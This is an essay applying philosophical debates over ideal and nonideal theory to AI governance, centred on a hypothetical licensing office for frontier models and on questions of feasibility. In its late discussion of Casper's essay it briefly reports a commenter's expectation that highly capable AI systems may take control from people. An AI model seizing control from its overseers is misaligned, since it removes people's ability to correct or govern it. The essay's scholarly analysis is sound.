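# Judging AI Governance Proposals by Ideal or Nonideal Standards

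## The question and the two traditions behind it

AI governance covers the laws, norms and institutions through which governments, companies and international bodies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Proposals include licences for developers, mandatory safety tests, pauses in development and treaties between states. Anyone judging such a proposal has to imagine it being carried out, either by the best institutions that people could run or by the governments and companies that exist.

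Political philosophers have argued over this choice since the 1970s, as the debate over ideal and nonideal theory. In ideal theory they ask what perfectly just or best institutions would be like, often assuming that everyone complies with the rules. In nonideal theory they ask which of the available arrangements is better, what to aim for, and how to act when people and institutions fall short. Economists have a parallel argument about the "second best", the best option left when one condition of the ideal cannot be met, which may look nothing like the ideal.

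### One licence, judged twice

One example of an AI governance proposal is a licence for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Models keep improving, so a law would need a test for which ones count as frontier models, such as the amount of computation used in training. A lab, meaning a company that develops these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, could not release one until a government office had examined it. The lab would submit its test results and safety plan, and the office would approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions.

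Suppose the office has 300 employees (a figure invented for illustration), many of whom have built such models themselves. Its budget is fixed for years ahead, and no minister can dismiss the director over an unpopular refusal. The examiners run their own tests, so they have a fair chance of catching a dangerous model before release. No lab gains by skimping on safety work, because its rivals need the same licence.

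With the same statute but different staff, the office might have 20 employees (again an invented illustration), none of whom has ever trained a large model. They read the labs' reports but lack the means to check them. The director answers to a minister who worries about losing investment to another country. The office approves applications almost automatically, the public takes approval as proof of safety, and a lab whose model does damage can cite that approval in its defence. A small newcomer without a legal department waits longest. The minister could also press the office to delay a lab's licence as punishment.

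The two offices differ in state capacity, meaning what a government can carry out given its staff, expertise, money, legal powers and access to information. Compliance can differ too. Under full compliance, every lab applies for a licence and reports honestly. Under partial compliance, some do, while others distort their results, hide a model or move abroad. People who agree about the dangers of AI and about what matters morally can still disagree about a licence because one has the large office in mind and the other the small one, often without either saying so.

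Several kinds of people have to make this judgment, at different points. Legislators vote on the statute, sometimes before anyone knows what budget the office will get. Policy staff at the labs, who have an obvious stake in the answer, advise their employers on whether to support the bill, fight it or ask for changes. Campaigners choose what to demand. Funders choose between paying for advocacy on licensing and training people who could staff the office.

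### What Rawls assumed

The modern debate starts with the American philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) looked for the principles that would regulate a perfectly just society. He made several assumptions, and the licence shows what each one does.

Full compliance is the assumption that nearly everyone accepts the principles and lives by them. Rawls asked which principles would be best if people kept to them, and left for later what to do about people who don't. Judging the licence this way means assuming that no lab trains a model in secret.

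He also assumed favourable conditions, meaning that economic, technological or cultural hardship is not severe enough to prevent just institutions from working. For a licensing office, that would mean a tax base, honest courts and enough AI specialists willing to work for the state.

Rawls wanted his assumptions about psychology to be realistic, which critics sometimes forget. He held fixed the general facts of human life, such as that material incentives move people, and rejected any principle that could not keep the support of such people. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he called his goal a "realistic utopia". A licensing scheme that works only if lab executives are indifferent to profit would therefore fail even as Rawlsian ideal theory.

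Finally, Rawls simplified by treating a society as a closed system, with no dealings with other societies. This may do little harm in a theory of domestic justice, but for frontier AI it leaves out a large part of the problem. Labs in different countries compete, and a model trained in one country can serve or harm people in all the others.

Rawls still thought actual injustice mattered. But he held that ideal theory gave "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems", so nonideal theory had to come afterwards. He thought an account of perfect justice would provide a standard for comparing societies, a target for reform and a way to judge which responses to injustice are permissible. The debate over whether ideal theory should come first took off only in the mid-2000s, with articles by Charles Mills and Amartya Sen.

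### Mills: what the ideal leaves out

Mills, a philosopher who wrote mostly about race, published *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology* (2005) in the feminist journal *Hypatia*. He objected to "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual" (quoted in Estrada's 2020 paper *Ideal theory in AI ethics*), but not to theorists having ideals or simplifying.

The argument depends on the difference between abstraction, which leaves details out, and idealisation, which assumes something false, such as a society whose members have always treated one another as equals. Mills thought that the false assumptions of ideal theorists consistently left out domination, exploitation, coercion and oppression. A theorist who starts from a society with no history of racism ends up with few tools for noticing racism. He thought the method seems natural to those who use it because people whose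 lives come closest to the idealised picture notice the least mismatch between it and the world. The theory then serves their interests whether or not anyone intends it to, which is why he called it ideology.

In a later reply in *Hypatia*, *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice* (2017), Hancox-Li works through formal models of injustice and concludes that the distinction this argument rests on, between idealisation and abstraction, is unhelpful. If that is right, pointing out that a theorist has assumed something false is not enough to fault the theory. The critic also has to show that the false assumption changes the answer to the question at hand.

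Mills's charge still holds in that narrower form, and it applies well to the licence. Many regulators are not independent. Assuming that they are may be harmless for some questions, such as what a licence application should contain. But whether to have a licence at all depends on whether the regulator is independent, as the two offices show. People whom officials have usually listened to probably find an impartial office easier to picture.

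### Sen: ranking without a best

Sen, an economist and philosopher, made a different criticism. His essay "What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?" (2006), which Goodin and Pettit reprint in *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, contrasts two approaches. The "transcendental" approach is to identify a perfectly just society, and the "comparative" approach is to rank alternatives as more or less just. Sen claims that answering the transcendental question, which Rawls and most of his successors focused on, is neither sufficient nor necessary for answering the comparative one.

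In *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture that previewed his 2009 book, Sen (2008) asked his audience to compare the United States as it then was, with more than 40 million people lacking medical insurance, with a United States that had cured this one defect and kept all the others. Neither is a just society. A theory that sorts societies only into "just" and "not just" would class both as "not just", though almost anyone can see which is better. Eighteenth-century opponents of slavery faced a similar comparison, since abolition would have left many other injustices in place.

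Sen argues that a description of a perfect society does not provide a way to measure how far real societies fall short of it. Departures from the ideal occur in different areas, such as liberty, income and fair procedure, and vary within each area, so someone has to weigh them against one another. Suppose, with scores invented for illustration, that we rate licensing offices from 0 to 10 for expertise and for independence, and the ideal office scores 10 on both. Office A scores 8 for expertise and 3 for independence, and office B scores 4 and 6. If both qualities count equally, A falls short by 2 + 7 = 9 points and B by 6 + 4 = 10, so A is nearer the ideal. If independence counts double, A falls short by 2 + 14 = 16 and B by 6 + 8 = 14, so B is nearer. Two people who agree on the ideal office can therefore rank A and B in opposite orders if they weigh the qualities differently.

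Sen also thinks we can compare alternatives without knowing the ideal, just as we can compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world. He adds that comparing alternatives two at a time must lead to a best one only if the ranking is complete (it covers every pair), transitive (if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z) and finite (it ranks a finite set of alternatives). Judgments of justice are often incomplete. In his example, three children quarrel over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. A utilitarian, an egalitarian and a libertarian may each give it to a different child, and each has a serious argument. But the three theorists can agree about a great deal, for instance that famine in a rich world is unjust, and Sen wants public reasoning to work with the rankings they share.

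Sen's essay also points out that a perfectly just society needs many institutions, including a working sovereign state, and that some countries lack them and cannot soon build them. A theory concerned only with perfect justice would have nothing to offer those countries. The same problem arises for global justice, and the essay cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel, for whom "global justice without a world government is a chimera". A comparative theorist can still rank the arrangements open to states without a world government, and anyone who drafts an AI treaty has to work under that condition.

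Kamm's *Sen on Justice and Rights*, a review essay on Sen's 2009 book, points out that Sen claims both that we can do without a theory of the ideal and that in action we should remove recognisable injustices rather than pursue perfection. One of these claims can be true while the other is false. For example, a campaigner might rank bills without any picture of the best regime, but still need to know where two slow paths of reform lead in order to choose between them.

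That is roughly the reply in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, a 2010 Crooked Timber blog post. Nonideal theorists also have to decide what to do when a more just state can be reached in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for later ones. According to the post, this part of nonideal theory requires ideal theory. Such choices are hard for the mountain analogy, because comparing the heights of two mountains doesn't involve travelling between them. A weak licensing office that can grow into a strong one may be worth choosing over a voluntary scheme that is somewhat better now but will stay as it is, and comparing only their present merits would not reveal this. It still doesn't follow that we need a theory of perfection, since a rough idea of a much better office would probably be enough. Sen seems right about choices between settled arrangements,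 but his critics have a point about choices between steps toward a better one.

### How the distinction reached AI

The vocabulary entered work on AI from two directions, once as a research programme and once as an accusation.

In *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2018), a political scientist then at Oxford, set out a research programme for the new field with three clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics and "AI ideal governance". Work on politics would cover how firms and governments will actually compete and cooperate, while work on ideal governance would start from the question "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what might we cooperate to build?" He thought the question was worth asking because people who know what they want can steer events towards it, and because an attractive common vision can itself make cooperation easier.

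Dafoe's supposition of sufficient cooperation is close to Rawls's full compliance, with states and firms in place of citizens. But he also wanted the ideal to be politically stable and to fit the incentives of powerful parties, which corresponds to Rawls's realistic psychology. He dropped Rawls's closed society because his subject was global from the start. He admitted that ideal governance was the least developed cluster in his document and in the field.

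The same document contains a good reason for caution about it. Dafoe wrote that, given an appealing and self-enforcing model, the remaining problem is sequencing, or finding the steps that lead there from the present. But in the pages on politics he listed six conditions under which states are more likely to cooperate over advanced AI, and judged AI worse placed than other domains on four of them. He thought that there was little consensus on what compliance would consist of, that others could not easily verify it, that a state that complied ran a large risk if its rivals did not, and that the temptation to defect was strong. He wrote this in 2018, and counted relatively cooperative relations between China and the West as a point in favour. If the difficulty lies in those four conditions, then sequencing is most of the problem.

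But he thought some ideals were more remote than others. He distinguished four kinds of international body: one that only sets safety standards, one that also verifies compliance and rules on violations, one strong enough to enforce the rules itself, and one that would develop the dangerous technology under its own monopoly. He thought the standards agency was almost certainly feasible. The monopoly would require great powers to give up something they have rarely given up.

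The accusation came two years later and concerned a different branch of AI research, in which computer scientists had been trying to make algorithms fair when they help decide who gets a job, a university place or parole. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, described this work as ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers state an ideal, for instance that belonging to a protected group should make no difference to the outcome. They turn it into a metric, a formula for the gap between groups. Then they adjust the algorithm until the gap closes, losing as little accuracy as possible. This method puts a number on the distance from perfection, a kind of measurement Sen had criticised.

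Their best evidence is an earlier experiment by Lipton and two colleagues with data from graduate admissions to a computer science programme. The algorithm had to select men and women at equal rates without access to an applicant's gender, so it used the applicant's subfield as a proxy. It favoured people in areas that many women already chose, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down people in areas with few women, such as machine learning. The selection rates came out equal, but the women who lost out were those in the fields with the fewest women.

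Fazelpour and Lipton add that a metric can miss an injustice completely. A judge who refuses parole to every defendant, whatever the facts, treats all groups alike. A gap between groups also doesn't show who caused it or whose job it is to repair it. An employer's figures, for example, may reflect what schools did years earlier. Companies can also use a good score to deflect criticism. One hiring platform advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on a single metric. Companies could use the small licensing office's stamp in much the same way.

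They still see a use for ideals. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they want people to treat an ideal as a hypothesis about how to solve a problem and to revise it when it fails in practice. The experiment supports this view by showing that closing a gap can hurt the people the ideal was supposed to help, in a case where the researchers ignored what had produced the gap. It tested only one kind of algorithm in one kind of decision, so how far the lesson applies to institutions is open to argument.

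Estrada extended the charge later the same year from fairness metrics to AI ethics as a whole. He asked why such a fast-growing field had changed the industry so little, and he looked for an explanation that did not accuse his colleagues of bad faith. Part of his answer is that AI ethics mixes many disciplines. Scholars with different training can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and build something together, but they would find it much harder to agree on what fairness requires in a particular police department. He also points to money, since the industry funds much of the research and abstract ideals rarely threaten it. His evidence is mostly his own observation of conferences and papers, so the explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

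It does suggest a useful suspicion about licences, since a coalition can unite behind "License frontier models" while its members have incompatible licensing offices in mind. But Estrada praised his field for having got over an "awkward obsession" with superintelligence, so he would presumably not have put frontier models high on a list of actual injustices. Even if we prefer the actual to the ideal, we need a separate argument about how large and how likely the harms are to decide which actual problems deserve attention.

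Someone with a real proposal on the desk can turn these disputes into questions and take them in order:

1. Decide what the ideal is for.
2. Test feasibility: who could bring the proposal about from where they now stand, and how probably?
3. Measure the capacity of the state that would have to carry it out.
4. Check for second-best effects, in case part of the ideal does more harm than none of it.
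5. Judge the transition, including what people owe one another on the way.
6. Decide what a lab should do while its rivals do not comply.
7. Decide what an advocate should ask for.

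## Deciding what the ideal is for

A campaigner who calls a licensing bill "far from ideal" may mean that a rival bill is better, that the bill leads away from the system she hopes to see in twenty years, or that things are bad enough to justify blocking the gates of a data centre. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, so anyone assessing her criticism has to find out which one she is making.

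An ideal is a benchmark when people use it to compare arrangements, as when a legislator scores two AI bills by how close each comes to the best regime she can describe. It is a target when it is the long-term goal of reform. A government that wants an international inspectorate for frontier models might choose its domestic laws over the next twenty years to move toward one. An ideal is a gauge when people use it to decide which responses to failure are permissible. A lab employee deciding whether she may leak a secret test report might ask how far her situation is from one in which nobody would need to leak.

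Rawls used his account of perfect justice for all three purposes, but an ideal that suits one purpose can be useless for another. His closed society, which has no dealings with other countries, may work as a benchmark for domestic justice, but only an extreme isolationist would try to create one. Similarly, a regime in which every lab tells the truth is a reasonable standard of perfection but a bad goal for treaty negotiators, because they would leave out the inspectors needed to catch labs that lie.

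### The ideal as a benchmark

Some comparisons do need an ideal. A bank clerk can't say which of two forged notes is the better copy without knowing what a genuine note looks like. If institutions were like banknotes, a similar rule would hold for them:

Arrangement x is better than arrangement y if and only if x deviates less from the ideal than y does.

Defenders of this rule can accept that we make some judgments without it. Rawls treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any theory had to respect, and he moved back and forth between judgments like that one and his picture of the ideal. Defenders can more plausibly claim that the rule explains our easy comparisons and that we need it for the hard ones, such as choosing between two long bills with different strengths.

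To apply the rule, someone has to say how to measure deviation. The obvious measure, counting the features a country shares with the ideal, can give the wrong answer. Suppose that in the ideal regime every lab reports its test results honestly, so there is no law to protect whistleblowers. By this count, a country that repealed its whistleblower law would move closer to the ideal, even though it needs the law precisely because its labs are not ideal. This is a second-best error, which comes from assuming that the option nearest to the best must be the next best. A defender can redescribe the ideal to include the law, on the view that a just society is better understood as one that can deal with wrongdoing than as one that never faces it. That fixes this case, but other features may interact in similar ways, and nobody has a list of them in advance.

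It is safer to measure deviation in something that matters for its own sake. Say the legislator cares only about the chance that a dangerous model gets out within five years, and that this chance is 20 per cent under bill A, 30 per cent under bill B and 5 per cent under the ideal regime (all invented for illustration). Bill A deviates from the ideal by 15 points and bill B by 25, so A is better. But she could have seen that by comparing 20 with 30. If she learns that the ideal regime would bring the chance down to 1 per cent, the deviations become 19 and 29, and A is still ahead by 10. Writing d for the quantity she wants to reduce and i for the ideal,

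d(x) − d(i) < d(y) − d(i) if and only if d(x) < d(y),

so the ideal cancels out. Adding more values, such as privacy or cheap access to medicine, doesn't bring it back. She then needs weights for combining the values, as Sen pointed out, and once she has the weights she can score the bills directly. This is the redundancy objection. A benchmark that measures likeness between institutions can mislead, and one that measures the underlying values has no work left for the ideal to do.

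If the ideal lay in the middle of a scale, it would not cancel out when we compare regimes. Government control over labs seems to be such a case, since too little lets reckless developers through and too much invites abuse. If the best level were 60 out of 100, for example, we would need to know that to see from the levels alone that a regime at 50 beats one at 80. But 60 is presumably best because it gives the best combination of safety and freedom from abuse, and we want as much of both as we can get. A legislator who can estimate both for each regime can compare regimes without knowing the ideal level.

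The political scientist David Wiens, in *Against Ideal Guidance* (2014), traced the redundancy of ideals to how theorists arrive at them. They start with basic values, which rank possible states of the world. They add assumptions about which states people could achieve, then write down principles that describe the highest-ranked of these. So anyone who has an ideal has already relied on a ranking, and can use that ranking to compare two bills. Eva Erman and Niklas Möller found faults in this paper, and in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again* (2022) Wiens accepted most of their criticisms and rebuilt the argument.

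Another worry in the rebuilt version is that the right trade-off between values depends on circumstances. Wiens thinks that vast social inequality can make it appropriate to restrict certain freedoms in ways that would be wrong among rough equals. AI policy probably has similar cases. A country might be right to let anyone download a powerful model if its defences against cyberattacks are excellent, and right to refuse if they are poor. A legislator who weighted values as she would in an ideal world with excellent defences would then score real bills wrongly.

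An ideal can still serve as a check on the values themselves. Suppose a legislator's scoring system ranks a world without any AI above one in which AI is safe and cures diseases. If she is sure that the second world is better, her system probably leaves something out. A detailed picture of a catastrophe can serve as a similar check, and people may find it easier to agree on than an ideal.

### The ideal as a gauge

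A similar redundancy problem affects the idea that an ideal determines which tactics are permissible. One version of that idea is that the means should resemble the end, so a movement for open and democratic control of AI must itself be open and democratic. This is often good advice, but as a strict rule it forbids too much. Nobody in the ideal regime leaks a lab's confidential documents, but it doesn't follow that an employee must keep quiet while her employer hides a danger. Defenders answer that the means only have to respect the values behind the ideal, but then we can consult those values directly, without the ideal.

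A subtler version of the argument starts from how severe the injustice is. Rawls held that only nonviolent disobedience is justified in a nearly just society, but that militant resistance may be justified in a deeply unjust one. If the difference depends on how far each society is from perfect justice, we need to know that distance before we choose our means.

We can test this by changing the lab and the ideal separately. Suppose the employee discovers that her lab has concealed evidence that its model helps people make weapons. Her situation is worse than she thought, and a leak that seemed wrong yesterday may be right today. Now suppose she discovers nothing about the lab, but a book persuades her that in an ideal society a citizens' assembly would vote on every new model. This also widens the gap between her lab and her ideal, but it seems to give her no better reason to leak. Evidence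 of actual wrongs changes which responses are permissible, and a loftier ideal doesn't provide any.

Rawls's own example can be explained without referring to a society's distance from the ideal. His nearly just society has free speech, fair votes and protection from arbitrary arrest, so peaceful protest can work there, and violence is unnecessary and likely to backfire. Someone with quite different views about perfect justice could accept all of that. But the argument rests on intuitions about a few cases, and philosophers have written less about ideals as gauges than as benchmarks and targets, so I would not call the matter settled.

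### The ideal as a target

There is a better case for using the ideal as a target, and it starts with Sen's mountain analogy, in which height stands for justice. Wiens reports that the philosopher John Simmons replied to Sen that a climber who wants to stand on the highest peak has to know which one it is. The nearest upward slope may lead to a lower summit, from which every path goes down.

Gaus (2018) answered critics of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* with a numerical example. A society has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, and it can leave each to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote. That makes 81 possible societies. With ten things to organise, there would be 59,049. At present a bureaucracy supplies public goods and the market does everything else, which scores 50 for justice. The ideal, a kind of market socialism, leaves private goods to the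 market and puts the rest to a vote, which scores 100.

One available reform is to let people vote on public goods. This would make the society more like the ideal, but while the market still sets incomes, the rich may be able to buy influence over the votes, and justice could fall to 40. Another reform is to let the bureaucracy set incomes. This would move the society away from the ideal of self-government by giving power to experts, yet it could raise justice to 60. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". It arises because institutions interact. If each one contributed to justice separately, every step towards the ideal would also make the society more just. The more institutions there are, and the more their effects depend on each other, the closer it comes to certain that a society will have to choose between becoming more just now and moving towards the ideal.

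Similarly, a government that wants the international inspectorate might improve safety soonest by handing model testing to its intelligence service, which has experts and knows how to keep secrets. But foreign inspectors would find it hard to work with such a secretive office. A public testing office, using methods that other countries could copy, might miss a larger number of dangerous models for some years but still bring the inspectorate closer.

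Until recently, people could only guess how much is lost by ignoring the ideal. Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026), in *Pursuing social progress*, simulated the problem with agents who move through artificial sets of possible societies. Some agents, the ideal-seekers, head for the ideal, while others, the problem-solvers, take whatever improvement is at hand. When the agents could move freely and knew the whole set of societies, the ideal-seekers always reached the ideal, as expected. The problem-solvers failed to reach it in a clear majority of runs, and on average they stopped well short. When the researchers added obstacles in a second experiment, the ideal-seekers still reached the ideal more often than the problem-solvers, but they failed at a substantial rate, and even those that succeeded were prone to large losses on the way.

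The researchers warn against basing a verdict on models this simple. I would add that one simplification favours the ideal-seekers, because each artificial universe keeps its shape throughout a run, so the summit doesn't move.

### Why the summit is hard to find

Real reformers lack that advantage, and they also don't know the route to the ideal. To pursue an ideal for twenty years, a government has to know which institutions would be best, which of these it could ever bring about, and which steps taken now would lead there. According to the epistemic objection to targets, nobody knows these things well enough to justify giving up a fairly certain improvement for the ideal.

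Agreement on principles does little to settle whether a reform counts as progress. Three people may all want AI to be safe and its benefits widely shared, yet one favours a single international laboratory to build the most powerful models, another wants several licensed companies under public inspection, and a third wants developers to publish their models while governments spend heavily on defences. A law that spread computing power among many firms would be a setback for the first and might be progress for the other two.

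Gaus argues that we can make a fair guess at the effects of one change to our society, because social scientists have studied societies like it. He doubts that we can do this for a society several changes away, and the ideal is even further away. Similarly, the best forecasters that the psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied can sometimes make useful predictions five or even ten years ahead, but do little better than chance much beyond that.

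Wiens has a more formal argument against using ideals as targets. Suppose a theorist describes the best AI regime under generous assumptions, such as honest labs and cooperative states. If people can bring this regime about, some other achievable regime might still be better, one she never considered because it didn't fit her assumptions. To rule that out, she has to find the best achievable regime, and then she can aim at that and no longer needs the original. If people can't bring her regime about, she might aim for the achievable regime most like it. But the most similar regime need not be the best, and she can only check by finding the best achievable one, which again makes the original unnecessary. Wiens doesn't assume that anyone can find the best achievable regime. If nobody can, he thinks that counts against using ideals as targets.

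This seems right about proof. But legislators rarely prove that a goal is the best one available, and a sketch of an ideal might give them a decent reason to think a goal is good. Wiens leaves some room for this. He allows that people might do best by aiming for something other than the best achievable regime, though he wants anyone who recommends an ideal for this purpose to compare the likely results of aiming for it with those of aiming elsewhere.

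### Why the summit moves

Reformers may change their minds about what is ideal as they learn, and the ideal itself may change with the circumstances. "As we approach the ideal, it changes before our eyes," Gaus writes. Nili adds in *The moving global Everest* that present policy can cause the change. When states repair moral failures that anyone could recognise without a theory, they may become able to aim for more. For example, a modest agreement to warn one another about AI accidents might build enough trust to make a once utopian treaty look ordinary. Karl Popper pointed out in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that if the goal is likely to change along the way, the steps already taken may turn out to lead away from the new one, and that the same can happen again after every correction.

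Fast technical change strengthens this moving-target objection. Suppose the planned inspectorate will watch large data centres because its designers assume that dangerous models require enormous amounts of computation. If engineers then learn to train equally dangerous models with much less, the inspectors will be watching the wrong buildings. If a discovery of this size came every four years (an invented figure), the goal of a twenty-year reform would become outdated about five times. By the first discovery, the inspectorate would already have staff, a headquarters and member governments that value their seats on its board, all of which would be reasons to keep it as it is.

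There is some evidence that plans for AI do age this quickly. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Stephen Casper points out that earlier AI safety research agendas addressed problems with "limited resemblance" to today's main ones. His four examples, which date from 2015 to 2020, are research plans rather than institutions, which usually take longer to build and are harder to abandon.

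### Smaller ideals and open-ended reform

Supporters of ideals have mostly responded by defending more modest ones. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that judges often agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. People can agree to protect endangered species, for instance, whether they care about humans, the animals or the environment as a whole. Berg proposes collecting such agreements about particular features of a good society, using research to find out whether the features are compatible, and treating the result as a goal that people may revise. On AI, people worried about human extinction, fraud or foreign spies could all agree that labs should report serious accidents to an outside body.

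Berg also argues that the second-best problem applies to those who want no ideal at all. If two societies differ only in that one dumps iron in the sea, we prefer the one with clean water. But iron feeds plankton that absorb carbon dioxide, so dumping it might be part of the best way to limit climate change. We would miss that if we compared societies two at a time, without a goal.

Berg's example of a useful mistake is civil unions. Americans in the 1990s probably couldn't have agreed on same-sex marriage as part of an ideal society, but they might have agreed on civil unions, which would have been a reasonable step towards it. She concedes that we can't expect always to be so lucky. This is the weak point in her argument, since we know only in hindsight that the step led the right way. Incomplete ideals make agreement easier, which matters a lot in politics, but they do little to keep the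 goal from shifting.

Hankins and colleagues credit Gaus and the philosopher Jacob Barrett with a different response, which is to build institutions that help a society learn from experiment. Someone who takes this approach judges a reform partly by what people would learn from it and how easily they could change it afterwards. A licensing law that expires after four years unless the legislature renews it would do well, especially if labs had to give researchers the data needed to judge whether it had worked. Letting several states try different rules would also do well. A law that created a powerful industry with a stake in keeping it would do badly, even if it came closer to somebody's ideal. Someone might still use the ideal to choose between two reforms that were otherwise about equal.

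This seems to me the best general answer to a moving target, but I have two reservations. First, a law that is easy to improve is also easy for a bad government to gut. Second, we have to survive our mistakes to learn from them, and an expiry date on a law helps little if the mistake is releasing a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Some rules may therefore deserve to be hard to change.

### Is AI ideal governance worth doing?

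These arguments bear directly on the branch of research that Dafoe called AI ideal governance, which critics say is dangerous, demotivating and useless for action. They call it dangerous because past utopian writers often prescribed one way of life for everybody and excused present suffering for the sake of the future. But a plan for governing AI can deal with institutions and leave private life alone. When Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, ran an informal survey on imagined utopias, the one built around individual freedom did much better than the less liberal ones. A planner can also treat a utopia as one possible goal and change it when a better one turns up.

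A distant ideal may discourage people by making the present look hopeless. A warning about extinction also needs less agreement than an ideal does, since almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. One reply is that different things motivate different people, and that hopes for a grander future have motivated many founders in Silicon Valley.

For someone judging a proposal, the most important objection to ideals is that they are useless. The World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021) suggests an answer. In one of its scenarios, machines do the dull work and people keep the fulfilling jobs. Someone who prefers that future has a reason to fund AI that works alongside people, while someone who would rather have machines do all the work has a reason to plan for a universal basic income. So an ideal can affect policy now. But here the ideal serves as a target, and both objections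 to targets apply. Defenders suggest choosing broad goals that can be reached in several ways, which helps to the extent that the goals are still specific enough to rule something out.

A harder problem is that any full account of a good society with advanced AI will sound bizarre, since the technology might end most paid work and greatly lengthen lives. An account of parliaments and the internet would have sounded similarly strange to an educated person a thousand years ago. Defenders of the research largely concede that a campaigner who offers legislators a full account may lose their trust on more immediate questions. That risk is a reason to leave detailed utopias out of testimony on a bill, but a much weaker reason not to think about them.

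Casper objects to the habit, common among people who work on AI safety, of picturing one decisive moment at which humanity either secures its future or loses it. He expects powerful AI to spread, as earlier technologies have, and the work of managing it to be "a neverending, unsexy struggle". He compares it to nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved the technical problem, since power stations and bombs reliably do what their operators want, but we remain in danger because of how states behave. He would therefore put the effort into giving governments more capacity, making the industry more open and accountable, and preparing better for disasters. These measures would be useful for many different long-term goals, which makes his list a good example of open-ended reform.

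A commenter on Casper's essay replied that the challenge will last "a few decades at most". On this view, systems much more capable than people will either take control from us or solve most of our coordination problems, making today's institutional difficulties obsolete either way. Casper answered that people can easily use this picture to justify harmful actions. The disagreement affects which kind of reform to prefer. Keeping options open is a good policy if there will be later chances to use them. If people are going to hand over control permanently, they need some idea beforehand of what they want to hand it to, even if only a list of outcomes to avoid. I don't think anyone can be confident about which of these will happen, and that is a reason to do some work on ideals without letting them decide many votes.

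Anyone who judges a proposal against an ideal should first say what the ideal is for. The campaigner who called the bill far from ideal would then have to explain what she meant. If she means that a rival bill is better, she can name the values at stake and compare the two bills on those. If she means that the bill leads the wrong way, she should say what it would make harder later, and what discovery would persuade her to drop her goal. If she wants to block the gates of the data centre, she needs to point to a wrong that someone is committing now and explain why a gentler protest would fail.

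## Testing whether a proposal is feasible

Campaigners who explain what their ideal is for soon hear that it is infeasible. People use that word for proposals that would break the laws of physics, proposals that nobody yet knows how to carry out, and proposals that a single committee chair opposes. Feasibility concerns whether, or how probably, particular agents can bring about an arrangement from their current position. Calling a proposal infeasible therefore means little unless the speaker specifies for whom and by when. Philosophers mostly agree on this, but they disagree about which obstacles count.

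### The odds for someone who tries

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, offers a yes-or-no test and a graded one. An outcome passes the yes-or-no test if some agent, within the relevant period, could do something with any chance at all of bringing it about. If P(O | A) is the probability of outcome O given that the agent does A, then

O is feasible if and only if there is an available action A with P(O | A) > 0.

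Her example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon rot. If a fruit-pickers' union nearby has nothing else to do, it is feasible that somebody will pick all the grapes. If only one person lives nearby, it is infeasible or nearly so. The union counts as an agent because it can make decisions and coordinate its members, which a crowd of strangers can't do. Many sentences about AI have "humanity" or "the industry" as their subject, and neither has a way to make decisions.

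Only hard constraints can make an outcome fail this test. They include the laws of logic and nature, but some are temporary, such as the absolute limit of a builder's budget. If nobody has yet invented a way to check what a data centre is computing, that is a hard constraint on a treaty requiring such checks next spring, but perhaps not on one requiring them in ten years. Lawford-Smith thinks the test has only a small role in politics because it excludes so little.

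Her graded test does more. The feasibility of an outcome is its probability given the best action open to the agent:

feasibility of O = P(O | best available A).

Soft constraints lower this probability without reducing it to zero. They include the economic system, entrenched institutions, culture and other people's motives. Lawford-Smith excludes the agent's own reluctance because she doesn't want people to escape a duty by being unlikely to perform it. She also excludes effort. A man who stages his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage may exhaust himself, but he can do it. Betting all one's money on black at a casino takes no effort, but it fails slightly more than half the time.

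Whether a proposal is feasible can also depend on who would carry it out. When Lawford-Smith wrote, Kim Jong-un could easily have let North Koreans leave, but it was hardly feasible for Australia to take them in, because that depended on Kim.

A proposal with low feasibility can still be worth pursuing if its outcome would be very good. Suppose a treaty would be worth 100 points and has a 5 per cent chance of success, while a reporting law would be worth 10 points and has a 40 per cent chance (all invented for illustration). If both take the same resources to pursue and failure does no harm, the treaty is the better choice because its expected value is 5 points, compared with 4 for the law.

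### Wiens's frontier

In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (2014), Wiens raises three objections to Lawford-Smith's account, in which some constraints rule out outcomes and others only make them less likely. One is that money, institutions and culture also have hard limits, even if nobody can say exactly where. Lawford-Smith partly anticipates this by treating the absolute limit of a budget as a hard constraint, though she lists institutions and culture only among the soft ones.

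He also appeals to ordinary speech. When Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, said that an African free trade area was not feasible by 2017, he was ruling it out entirely. But his reason was the state of the continent, not logic or physics.

Wiens's remaining objection is that Lawford-Smith's definition leaves out motivation. It assumes that the agent tries, but decent people may be unable to bring themselves to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate too. He thinks this happened when economic cooperation broke down between the world wars. Lawford-Smith makes the assumption for a moral reason, but Wiens thinks a definition of feasibility shouldn't take for granted that its purpose is to set the limits of our duties. He considers all of his objections reasons to look for an alternative, but none of them conclusive.

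His own account starts from the economist's production possibility frontier, which marks the combinations of goods that an economy can produce with its labour, capital and materials. Wiens adds technology, human abilities, institutions and motivation to the list of inputs. He holds that an outcome is feasible only if people can obtain resources that would enable them to bring it about, and he leaves open what else feasibility might require.

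The stock of resources can change, because people can invest what they have and, within limits, convert one resource into another. A legislature might use a little political will to pass a law requiring labs to report accidents. If the reports alarmed voters, they might support inspections that they would have rejected the year before. In that case, inspections would have been feasible all along, but only by passing the reporting law first.

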